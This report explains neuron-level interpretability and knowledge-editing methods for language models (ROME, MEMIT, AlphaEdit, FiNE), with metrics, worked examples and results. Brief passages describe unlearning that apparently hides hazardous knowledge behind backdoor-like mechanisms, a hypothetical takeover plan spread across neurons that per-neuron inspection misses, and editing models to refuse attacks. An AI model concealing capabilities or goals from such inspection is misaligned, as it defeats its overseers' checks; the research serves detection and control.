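| Task | Prompt and correct verb | Counterpart and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents", are | "The parent", is |
| Subject inside a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers", like | "The athlete that the manager", likes |
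| Relative clause in between | "The athlete that the managers like", does | "The athletes that the managers like", do |
| Prepositional phrase in between | "The secretaries near the cars", have | "The secretary near the cars", has |

For each task, they scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts, took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. They varied the number of units and measured two quantities:

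faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_none) / (M_full − M_none)

completeness = (M_rest − M_none) / (M_full − M_none)

M is the average logit margin of the correct verb over its counterpart. M_full is the margin for the intact model. M_circuit is the margin with all units outside the circuit set to their mean values, M_rest is the margin with the units in the circuit set to theirs, and M_none is the margin with every unit set to its mean. Suppose the four margins are 4.0 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit, 0.7 for the rest and 0.5 for none. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.94, and completeness is (0.7 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.06. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

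Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons with circuits built from the coordinates of the feed-forward output m, attention outputs and the residual stream. They also built circuits from SAE features for these three kinds of vectors, using eight times as many features as each vector has coordinates. With integrated gradients as the score, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than those made of coordinates of m, but still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Using RelP instead closed this gap. With about 200 neurons, both scores were almost perfect.

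Much of the earlier case against neurons therefore rested on a poor comparison, because studies that used coordinates of m as the "neuron" baseline were measuring units with no special status. The result was similar when the researchers selected neurons without the counterpart prompts, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. The comparison was also fairly favorable to SAEs, because a circuit could include an SAE's error term as a unit.

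The two hundred neurons make up at most 0.04 per cent of the model's feed-forward neurons, but they don't determine the verb by themselves. During the test, attention still operates and the other neurons still supply their average contribution. That average can include everything the prompts have in common, such as the signal that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to account for the difference between singular and plural.

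Reproducing the model's behaviour takes many more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons, which allow up to about 500,000 connections on a given prompt, and removed the weakest connections first. They needed about 100,000 to keep faithfulness above 80 per cent. (They call this 10 per cent of the candidates, but it is 20 per cent of the maximum they give.) So even when 200 neurons can reproduce the model's choice, it can still be hard to follow how they produce it.

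The benchmark tested only SAEs, so the experiment also leaves open the comparison with transcoders. Subject-verb agreement is one of the most common patterns in English, so training plausibly produces neurons dedicated to it, but it may not do so for a rare fact.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied a task closer to factual recall, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier work with cross-layer transcoders had found groups of features for Dallas, Texas and Austin in another model. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

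On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. Of these, 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions were sorted into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying the values in a group by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

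One "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, mattered across the dataset. Scaling it between zero and twice its normal value could flip the model's first choice from the capital to the state on most questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that a single neuron can control one step of the reasoning. But the neuron doesn't store the fact about Austin, since it affects the answers about many states' capitals.

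The circuit looks tidier than it is because a person selected 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, only 9 per cent of the neurons that passed the threshold. The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand before tracing any circuits, and chose a separate scaling factor for each group. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

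### Why a sparse circuit can contain polysemantic neurons

The neurons in the "Texas" circuit do not all match their group labels. One of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description mainly about Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". These neurons can contribute to the answer "Austin" on this prompt and do different things on others.

A small circuit shows that only a few neurons matter for a given set of prompts. Finding out whether each neuron has a single meaning requires looking at everything else that activates it. For example, a neuron might activate both after a plural subject and in Korean text. If none of the subject-verb agreement prompts contain Korean, the neuron would appear to respond only to plural subjects, and the circuit's faithfulness would be the same as if it did.

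Small circuits are evidence against some forms of superposition. If the model had spread the difference between singular and plural thinly over 10,000 neurons, the top 200 could not have accounted for almost all of the margin. But each of the 200 could still take part in many other small circuits.

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an informal study of one base model, found small sets of neurons with large causal effects. Many of these neurons were easier to describe by their role, such as selecting an answer or suppressing common words, than by a concept. The study used only a few types of prompt and intervened mainly at the last token.

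Conversely, a fact can have a large circuit whose neurons are mostly readable. Shone and Dunlap found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the neurons behind a fact are numerous but mostly represent concepts related to it.

### The case that neurons are already clean

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published the most optimistic case for neurons, in an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He co-wrote some of the papers that introduced the cat-and-car neuron and the idea of superposition, but now thinks he misread the evidence. The essay's demonstration with 18 *Lion King* neurons shows that a group of neurons can matter for an answer, but its broader argument depends on what individual neurons respond to.

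His main estimate, for Qwen3-32B, is that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* explains that a pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Counting poles makes sense for gated neurons, which write opposite vectors at positive and negative values, but it also makes the result look better than counting whole neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could be different.

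Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary. The result depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. The audit tool also wrongly reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

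He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In another example, which the blog thezvi quotes from the essay, a neuron fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali also contained "pr" words.

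### The older evidence, reread

Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes suppress it. The flames and the pool table are the most persuasive evidence, because we would not expect a neuron for a mixture of cats and cars to respond to them. A 30 October revision to the essay clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

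He also disputes the circuit first used as an example of superposition. In that circuit, a car detector fed into several neurons for dogs. He and his co-authors had interpreted this as a way to store the car feature for later neurons to read out. When he looked again, he found no later neuron that reads the combination. He knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

The other main reason for pessimism was the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and data, and now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. If superposition were mainly a response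 to a shortage of neurons, we would expect the smaller networks to have more of these unrelated combinations.

These results weaken the historical case for superposition in image models. They are weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent a far larger number of specific things, including names and facts.

### Nanda's objections and the 1.7 per cent

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The objection is hard to dismiss because a broad enough description can fit almost any set of examples. "V shape" is testable, but a label like "things related to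 travel" could cover many unrelated contexts.

Nanda also doubts that a description of individual neurons can be complete. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could take on another role, as part of a plan to take over the world, when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The code would then be spread over two neurons, as in the pentagon, and studying each neuron's strongest activations separately would miss it.

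Other critics accept less of the argument. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, since researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the model uses it.

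The 1.7 per cent figure needs the same care. It is the share of neurons in GPT-2 XL that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found interpretable by its most generous measure. The project counted whole neurons, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the neurons' activations. The 2026 estimate is for a much newer model, counts poles, and is based on whether each pole has one main job. thezvi, which is broadly favourable to the essay, therefore warns against reading the two numbers as a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

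A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of 500 is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the change. Since the model is the same, most of the difference between 1.7 and 90 must come from better tools and a different standard. The two GPT-2 XL figures do not show how much each contributes.

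A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They group the small circuits that involve a neuron into "modes" and ask whether the neuron has one mode, mostly one or several. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

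Their approach answers part of Nanda's objection, because they test each description by using it to predict when a neuron fires and to write new text that should activate that neuron. They also include random directions as a baseline, since a skilled describer might find a theme in any direction, not just a neuron's. But Cammarata is one of the five authors, all at Goodfire, so the findings still need independent replication.

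### One meaning can still serve many facts

Shone and Dunlap provide some independent support by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its only effect in both cases is to add the token "John". An automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

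This neuron could rank near the top for the authorship of the Gospel, and ablating it could lower the probability of the right answer. But changing its output weights to promote another name would also affect the answer about the password tool. A neuron with a single clear meaning can therefore contribute to several facts. If most neurons have a single clear meaning, researchers can more easily tell why a neuron ranks highly, but an editor still has to avoid damaging other facts that depend on the same word, person or place.

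The two poles can also hide a neuron's importance and give an edit opposite effects in different contexts. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 on prompts about Texas and −3 on prompts about ships. Its average over an equal mixture of both is −0.5, so it can look unimportant even though it has a strong effect on each. It is better to rank its positive and negative activations separately. Zeroing the neuron removes both contributions. If an editor instead adds a vector v to its output weights, the layer's output changes by 2v on the Texas prompts and −3v on the ship prompts, so an edit that makes "Houston" more likely in one context makes it less likely in the other. Testing only on Texas prompts would not reveal this.

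These problems can be manageable for temporary control. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they output, then used their output vectors to steer open models about as well as trained methods did. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

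Removing knowledge is harder. Shone and Dunlap also examined published models whose developers had tried to make them unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge behind backdoor-like mechanisms rather than remove it. So if a model stops giving an answer after its weights change, that is weak evidence that the neurons behind the answer no longer support it.

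## How editing methods change what neurons write

Suppressing or doubling a neuron's value affects a model only while the researcher intervenes. Knowledge editing requires a lasting change, which most methods make by modifying W_down, the matrix that holds the neurons' output weights. Researchers call these locate-then-edit methods because they first choose a place in the network and then calculate a change to the weights there. *AnyEdit++* (2026) and *LOKI* (2026), which propose new editing methods, both still describe W_down as the standard target.

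One advantage of editing W_down is that the layer's output, m = z W_down, is linear in it, so for given neuron values z, an editing method can solve directly for weights that produce a desired output. A change to W_up would have to pass through the nonlinearity first. Editing W_down also leaves the neurons' input weights as they are, so neurons in the edited layer still respond to the same inputs, and only what they write changes.

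### What counts as a successful edit

In *FiNE*, Yang, Pan and colleagues used a test case in which they edited Llama-2-7B to give Galician instead of Russian as the official language of the Soviet Union. Researchers often use false facts to test edits because the model is unlikely to give the new answer before the edit. The table shows what an ideal edit would do.

| Property | Example prompt | Desired answer |
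|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The official language of the Soviet Union is | Galician |
| Generalisation | In the Soviet Union, the official language was | Galician |
| Locality, different subject | The official language of Russia is | Russian |
| Locality, different relation | The capital of the Soviet Union is | Moscow |
| Portability | Was Russian the official language of the Soviet Union? | No |

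Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, and generalisation is success on other wordings of it. Locality, which some papers call specificity, is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. Portability tests whether the model also changes its answers to questions that depend on the edited fact.

Benchmarks score these properties differently. CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled to test ROME, counts an edit as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. If the new answer, "Galician", had a probability of 5 per cent and the old one, "Russian", had 4 per cent, the edit would pass even if another word were more probable than both. To test locality, CounterFact uses other subjects for which the old answer is true, and the old answer must remain more probable than the new one. Because each test compares only two answers, a model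 that produced noise would score about 50 per cent on all of them.

KnowEdit, a later benchmark, requires the new answer to be the model's first choice. Its locality score is the share of unrelated prompts on which the first choice is the same as before the edit, so an edit that does nothing would get a perfect locality score. KnowEdit's locality prompts also nearly always keep the subject and change the relation. Pan and colleagues report that only 0.9 per cent of the locality prompts in its main set of false facts change the subject. A method can therefore have good locality on CounterFact and poor locality on KnowEdit.

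### ROME step by step

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact at a time in a single feed-forward layer. Meng and colleagues chose a middle layer using causal tracing. They treat W_down as a memory that returns a value when given a key. Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key and value, but in ROME the key is the whole vector z, with one number per neuron, and the value is the layer's whole output m.

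1. Find the key k\*. Run the model on texts that end with the subject, such as "Soviet Union", and record all the post-activation values in the chosen layer at the subject's last token. ROME averages these values over 50 short random beginnings, so that the key depends on the subject and not on the words before it.
2. Find the value v\*. Replace the layer's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the predictions for "Soviet Union is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The weights do not change in this step.
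3. Change W_down so that k\* produces v\*.

In the notation of this report, with z on the left of the matrix, the third step is:

W_down′ = W_down + g (v\* − k\* W_down)

g = C⁻¹k\* / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

The bracket in the first line is the missing part of the output, a vector of length d. The vector g has one number for each neuron, so row i of W_down changes by g_i times the missing part. The update is called "rank-one" because every neuron's row changes by a multiple of the same vector. The denominator scales these changes so that the output changes by exactly the missing part when the neurons take the values in k\*.

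The entry of C for neurons i and j is the average of z_i z_j over a sample of Wikipedia, so the diagonal holds each neuron's average squared value. Multiplying by C⁻¹ moves the change away from activity patterns that are common in that text.

### The edit in the toy layer

In the toy layer with "Paris" and "Rome", the neuron values are (2, 1, 0) and the rows of W_down are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (5, 0). The output is (4, 3), and "Paris" leads "Rome" 6 to 4. Suppose we want the output to be (4, 8), which would put "Rome" ahead 9 to 6. We would need to add (0, 5) to the current output.

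If C is the identity matrix, g is k\* divided by the sum of its squared entries, or (2, 1, 0)/5 = (0.4, 0.2, 0). The update therefore adds (0, 2) to row 1 and (0, 1) to row 2. The new output is 2·(2, 2) + 1·(0, 4) = (4, 8), as required. The third neuron has zero activation on this prompt, so its row stays the same.

We could also get (4, 8) by changing a single neuron's row. Neuron 1 has the value 2, so adding (0, 2.5) to its row is enough, while neuron 2 has the value 1 and needs (0, 5). The table compares the three edits on the original prompt and on two others whose outputs should have stayed the same.

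| Edit | Output at (2, 1, 0) | Output at (0, 1, 0) | Output at (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Rank-one update | (4, 8) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Neuron 1 only | (4, 8) | (0, 3) | (2, 2.5) |
| Neuron 2 only | (4, 8) | (0, 8) | (2, 0) |

On other prompts where only neuron 2 is active, the rank-one update changes the output, but the edit to neuron 1 does not. Where only neuron 1 is active, both edits change the output, and the single-neuron edit changes it more. Editing fewer neurons therefore does not necessarily make an edit more local, because it concentrates the unwanted changes on prompts that use those neurons. How local the edit is depends on how often other prompts activate them.

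C supplies that information. Suppose neuron 1's squared value averages 4 on ordinary text and neuron 2's averages 0.25, and ignore the products between neurons. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 4, 0) and g is (0.1, 0.8, 0), so row 1 changes by (0, 0.5) and row 2 by (0, 4). The output on the original prompt is still (4, 8), but most of the change is now in neuron 2, which is usually less active. The average squared spillover on ordinary text falls from 16.25 for the first rank-one update to 5.

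The toy model has only one token position, but in a real transformer ROME makes its change at the subject, and attention has to carry the effect from there to the last token. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) used neuron-level attribution to trace the effects of edits by several methods. Attention in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the promotion of the new answer, while attention and feed-forward layers together suppressed the old one. This fits the earlier evidence that attention extracts the answer from the subject's position.

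### How well ROME does on single facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, restoring the model after each one. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
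| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

MEND trains a separate network to predict suitable weight changes. Models edited with MEND or ordinary fine-tuning often gave the new answer for other subjects, while those edited with limited fine-tuning often failed to give it when the prompt was reworded. Only ROME scored well on all three properties. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician across several wordings and still described Robert Millikan as a physicist.

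Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with limited fine-tuning, using 50 facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less likely to rate it as more fluent. Meng and colleagues conclude that ROME causes a small loss of fluency that their automatic measures do not detect.

### MEMIT: many facts at once

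ROME's formula edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. MEMIT can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the difference in terms of what each method optimises. ROME treats the new fact as an equation that the new weights must satisfy exactly, and then minimises the disturbance to everything else. MEMIT adds the error on the new facts to the error on the old ones and minimises the total. For one layer and a first batch of facts, its solution is:

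Δ = (K₀ᵀK₀ + KᵀK)⁻¹ KᵀR

Each row of K holds the neuron values for one new fact, and each row of R holds the missing part of that fact's output. K₀ holds the neuron values for knowledge to preserve, usually 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, so K₀ᵀK₀ has the same role as C.

In the toy layer, with K₀ᵀK₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT divides by 6 instead of 5. It adds about (0, 1.67) to row 1 and (0, 0.83) to row 2. The output becomes (4, 7.17), so "Rome" still has the highest score. This compromise lets MEMIT combine many facts whose exact equations might conflict, but it can leave an individual edit short of its target.

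Editing the same model repeatedly causes problems. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time. The locality score declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT, which means the edits increasingly affected other facts. ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT, but MEMIT's efficacy was lower.

### AlphaEdit: keeping out of directions already in use

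Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off between new and old facts. They allow only changes that have no effect on the outputs for preserved knowledge. In matrix terms, the update must satisfy K₀Δ = 0, so that K₀(W_down + Δ) = K₀W_down. To ensure this, they compute the eigenvectors of K₀ᵀK₀. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a pattern across neurons that never occurs in the preserved facts. The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along such patterns, and the update for a first batch becomes:

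Δ = (PKᵀK + I)⁻¹ PKᵀR

The identity matrix I comes from a term that penalises large changes. For later batches, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit also include the neuron values of facts they have already edited.

Suppose the toy layer must preserve its output for the neuron values (1, 0, 0). Row 1 then cannot change, so the whole edit has to be made in row 2. Without the penalty, AlphaEdit would add (0, 5) to row 2, the last edit in the table above. With the penalty, it adds (0, 2.5) and the output is (4, 5.5). That is still a large change to row 2, and it fully affects any prompt that uses neuron 2 and is missing from the preserved sample.

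*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) warns that the projection can weaken an edit whose key overlaps strongly with preserved knowledge. It describes AlphaEdit as MEMIT's update multiplied by P, which would overstate the problem. In the toy example, projecting the rank-one update this way would leave only the (0, 1) in row 2 and give an output of (4, 4). Fang and colleagues' formula instead solves for the best update within the permitted directions, so it can partly compensate for what the projection removes. But neither version could make the edit if the key lay entirely in preserved directions.

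For their main test, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in the same model, in batches of 100.

| | Llama 3 8B, efficacy | Llama 3 8B, locality | GPT-J, efficacy | GPT-J, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 89.5 | 16.2 | 83.1 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 | 98.6 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 | 99.8 | 75.5 |

The locality scores for ROME and MEMIT on Llama 3 are close to the 50 per cent expected from noise, and the edited models had largely stopped working. AlphaEdit avoided this collapse, and Llama 3 kept its original performance on six general language tasks after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. The other methods brought that performance close to zero after 2,000 edits. On GPT-J, where MEMIT still worked, AlphaEdit improved locality by about 12 points and hardly changed efficacy.

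Even with AlphaEdit, locality on Llama 3 fell by almost 22 points. Fang and colleagues prove that the edit leaves preserved knowledge unaffected, but the proof covers only the neuron values in K₀. As *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out, the method computes the permitted directions once, from a fixed sample, and a CounterFact prompt about another subject can produce neuron values outside that sample.

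The guarantee is also approximate for the sample itself. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat those up to 0.01 as zero. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit changes the outputs for preserved facts in Llama 3 8B. The change was above zero, grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's. *BetaEdit* attributes both this change and the collapse of models after very long series of edits to the approximate null space. AlphaEdit can still have better locality scores after 2,000 edits, because a change in a layer's output does not always change the model's answer.

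### Editing knowledge neurons

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit selected layers without selecting individual neurons. They can change every neuron's row of W_down, some more than others. Neuron-level methods first select a few rows and change only those.

Dai and colleagues edited the output weights of knowledge neurons in BERT. To update a fact, they subtracted the old answer's embedding from each neuron's output weights and added a scaled-up copy of the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's first choice for about a third of the facts, and for none when they changed random neurons in the same way. To erase a whole relation, such as place of birth, they set to zero the output weights of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among that relation's facts. This made BERT much worse at predicting facts of that kind and affected other relations far less.

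The random-neuron control shows that the choice of neurons matters for this kind of update. But the method has not worked well in larger models that generate text. In GPT-2 XL, it raised efficacy on CounterFact by only 6.5 points over the unedited model. In Pan and colleagues' tests on KnowEdit, it made GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B less likely to give the new answer.

The fixed formula used in the knowledge-neuron edit may be part of the reason. The edit adds a vector of preset size, with no test of whether the model then gives the new answer, whereas ROME adjusts v\* until it does. In a gated layer, adding the new answer's embedding can even make that answer less likely, because this happens wherever the neuron's value is negative.

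### FiNE: a few neurons, with learned changes

FiNE (Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing), by Pan and colleagues, also edits a few rows but learns what to write in them. It takes the five neurons with the highest direct contribution to each token of the old answer, leaving out the last three layers. On average this gives about 20 neurons per fact. FiNE then learns a separate vector to add to each neuron's output weights, using gradient descent on three terms:

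- the probability of the new answer, which should rise;
- the model's predictions within the prompt itself, which should stay the same;
- the probability of repeating the new answer straight after giving it, which should fall.

Training stops after 50 steps, or earlier if the new answer reaches a probability of 0.9. In Llama-2-7B, FiNE changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME and 230 million for MEMIT, and it runs four to six times faster than either in single precision.

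The table gives results for single edits of false facts from KnowEdit in Llama-2-7B. The AlphaEdit figures come from Yang and colleagues' *FiNE*, an extended journal version of Pan and colleagues' paper. "Alias" measures success when the prompt uses another name for the subject. "Other relations" is the share of answers about the subject's other attributes that stay the same. "Other objects" applies when a relation has several correct answers, and is the share of the other correct answers that remain after the edit. Fluency falls when the text becomes repetitive.

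| Method | New answer | Alias | Other relations | Other objects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 27.0 | 27.8 | – | – | 583 |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 21.3 | 21.8 | 73.7 | 68.7 | 561 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 | 40.5 | 577 |
| MEMIT | 98.0 | 76.2 | 45.0 | 40.1 | 562 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.5 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 592 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 | 72.8 | 561 |
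| FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 65.0 | 542 |

FiNE's biggest advantage is on questions about other facts about the edited subject, where ROME changed about half the answers. After ROME edited Llama-2-7B to give Galician as the official language of the Soviet Union, the model named A Coruña, a city in Galicia, as the capital. After the same edit with MEMIT it answered "Galicia", and with FiNE it still answered "Moscow".

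A ROME edit to the Soviet Union's language is likely to affect answers to other questions about the Soviet Union. In a prompt such as "The Soviet Union's capital is", the model processes "Union" before "capital", so the neuron values at "Union" cannot depend on which relation the question is about. ROME adds the same vector there for every question about the Soviet Union, and later layers must limit its effect to questions about language. FiNE chooses neurons at the last token, where the model has already processed both the subject and the relation. CounterFact does not measure this difference between the methods because its locality prompts change the subject and not the relation.

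### What the choice of neurons adds

In the table's most informative control, Pan and colleagues replaced the selected neurons with random ones and kept the training procedure. Llama-2-7B still gave the new answer in 98.9 per cent of cases. Llama-3-8B did so in 100 per cent, the same as with the selected neurons, while GPT-J fell from 99.8 to 85.6 per cent. Since FiNE learns the vectors by gradient descent, it can make them as large as necessary, provided some of the neurons are active on the prompt.

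The selected neurons made a clearer difference when the prompt used another name for the subject. Success on these prompts rose from 73.9 to 89.8 per cent in Llama-2-7B, from 79.0 to 89.6 in Llama-3-8B and from 60.8 to 90.6 in GPT-J. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to something broader than the exact wording.

Selecting neurons improved locality much less. In Llama-2-7B, 89.4 per cent of answers about other relations stayed the same with random neurons, about 3 points lower than with selected ones. In GPT-J, random neurons scored slightly higher than selected ones, at 85.0 versus 84.2 per cent, but their edits also failed more often, which raises the locality score. FiNE's lead over ROME on other relations therefore seems to come mostly from changing a few rows and training on the actual question, and only a little from finding the right neurons.

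In Llama-2-7B, selecting more neurons per answer token, up to 20, generally improved portability but slightly reduced locality. Including the last three layers, which FiNE normally excludes, lowered fluency from about 548 to 408 and the score for other relations from 92.6 to 75.5.

FiNE does little to change the model's answers about what follows from an edited fact. In Llama-2-7B, it raised success on prompts that test the logical implications of an edit from 26.1 to 28.8 per cent, and on prompts that require reasoning with the new fact from 26.2 to 41.5 per cent. ROME and MEMIT did no better. In-context editing, which leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, reached 70.2 and 71.2 per cent on the same two tests. The model can evidently reason with a new fact given in the prompt, so most of these failures come from how the weight edits store the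 fact.

### Later neuron-level editors

Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on newer models and added AlphaEdit. In Qwen3-14B, FiNE preserved 96.5 per cent of answers about other relations, compared with 55.1 for AlphaEdit and 49.3 for ROME. With each method, the edited model gave the new answer in at least 97 per cent of cases. In Qwen2.5-3B, the figures for other relations were 83.3, 52.6 and 45.3. Despite its projection, AlphaEdit still changed many answers about other relations in both models, perhaps because it still takes its key at the subject.

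These were single edits, and FiNE has no special mechanism for handling many. When Pan and colleagues increased the number of edits in GPT-J from 100 to 800, FiNE became less accurate but still worked, and it came close to MEMIT on several measures. ROME already performed poorly at 100 edits.

Two other neuron-level methods are designed for long series of edits. NSE, which Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Neuron-level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, selects neurons in several layers by their activation values and changes only those, repeating the selection as it goes. It also calculates the target outputs with the model's original weights, so that errors from earlier edits do not affect later targets. NMKE, from *Edit Less, Achieve More* (2025), distinguishes neurons active across most prompts from those active only on particular ones, and uses the distinction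 to choose which rows each batch of edits may change. Both methods select neurons largely by activation, which is a poor guide to what an answer depends on but a sensible criterion for choosing what to edit. Changing the row of a neuron that is nearly silent on the edited prompt can do little to the new output and only creates spillover elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues also adapted FiNE to make models refuse harmful requests. They first edit the neurons whose values differ most between a safe and an unsafe response, then apply ordinary FiNE to the opening tokens of the safe response. In Qwen3-14B, the share of safe responses to the attacks used for editing rose from 21.6 to 98.5 per cent. On variations with new questions or new attack prompts, it rose from 29.7 to 97.8 per cent on average, while performance on general tasks stayed about the same. Editing random neurons instead made the results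 considerably worse, unlike in most of the factual edits. Because the second step trains only on the first few tokens, the model may mainly have learned to begin with a refusal. Fluency also fell from 8.2 to 5.4, which suggests its responses became more repetitive.

*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) found that a model that processes images may hold knowledge about the same person or object in separate pathways for images and text. An edit can then succeed when the question includes both a picture and a name, but fail when it includes only one of them. An editor who selects neurons using the combined prompt would not notice this failure, so tests of generalisation for these models should also include the picture alone and the name alone.

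## Whether locating knowledge shows where to edit

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the inference that if certain units cause an answer, their weights are the ones to change. ROME applies this to layers and FiNE to neurons. An editor has a reason to look for the site first only if an edit there works better than an equally large edit elsewhere. A successful edit at the located site is evidence that editing there works, but not that it works better.

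### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Meng and colleagues chose the layer that ROME edits from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. Tracing locates individual facts in different layers, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether each fact is easiest to edit in the layers where tracing locates it.

They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completes correctly. For each fact they restored the outputs of five consecutive feed-forward layers at a time, and for each layer they kept the largest effect at any token. They expressed this effect as the share of the lost probability that came back:

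tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

ROME and MEMIT work well when they edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but for many facts the causal tracing effect peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

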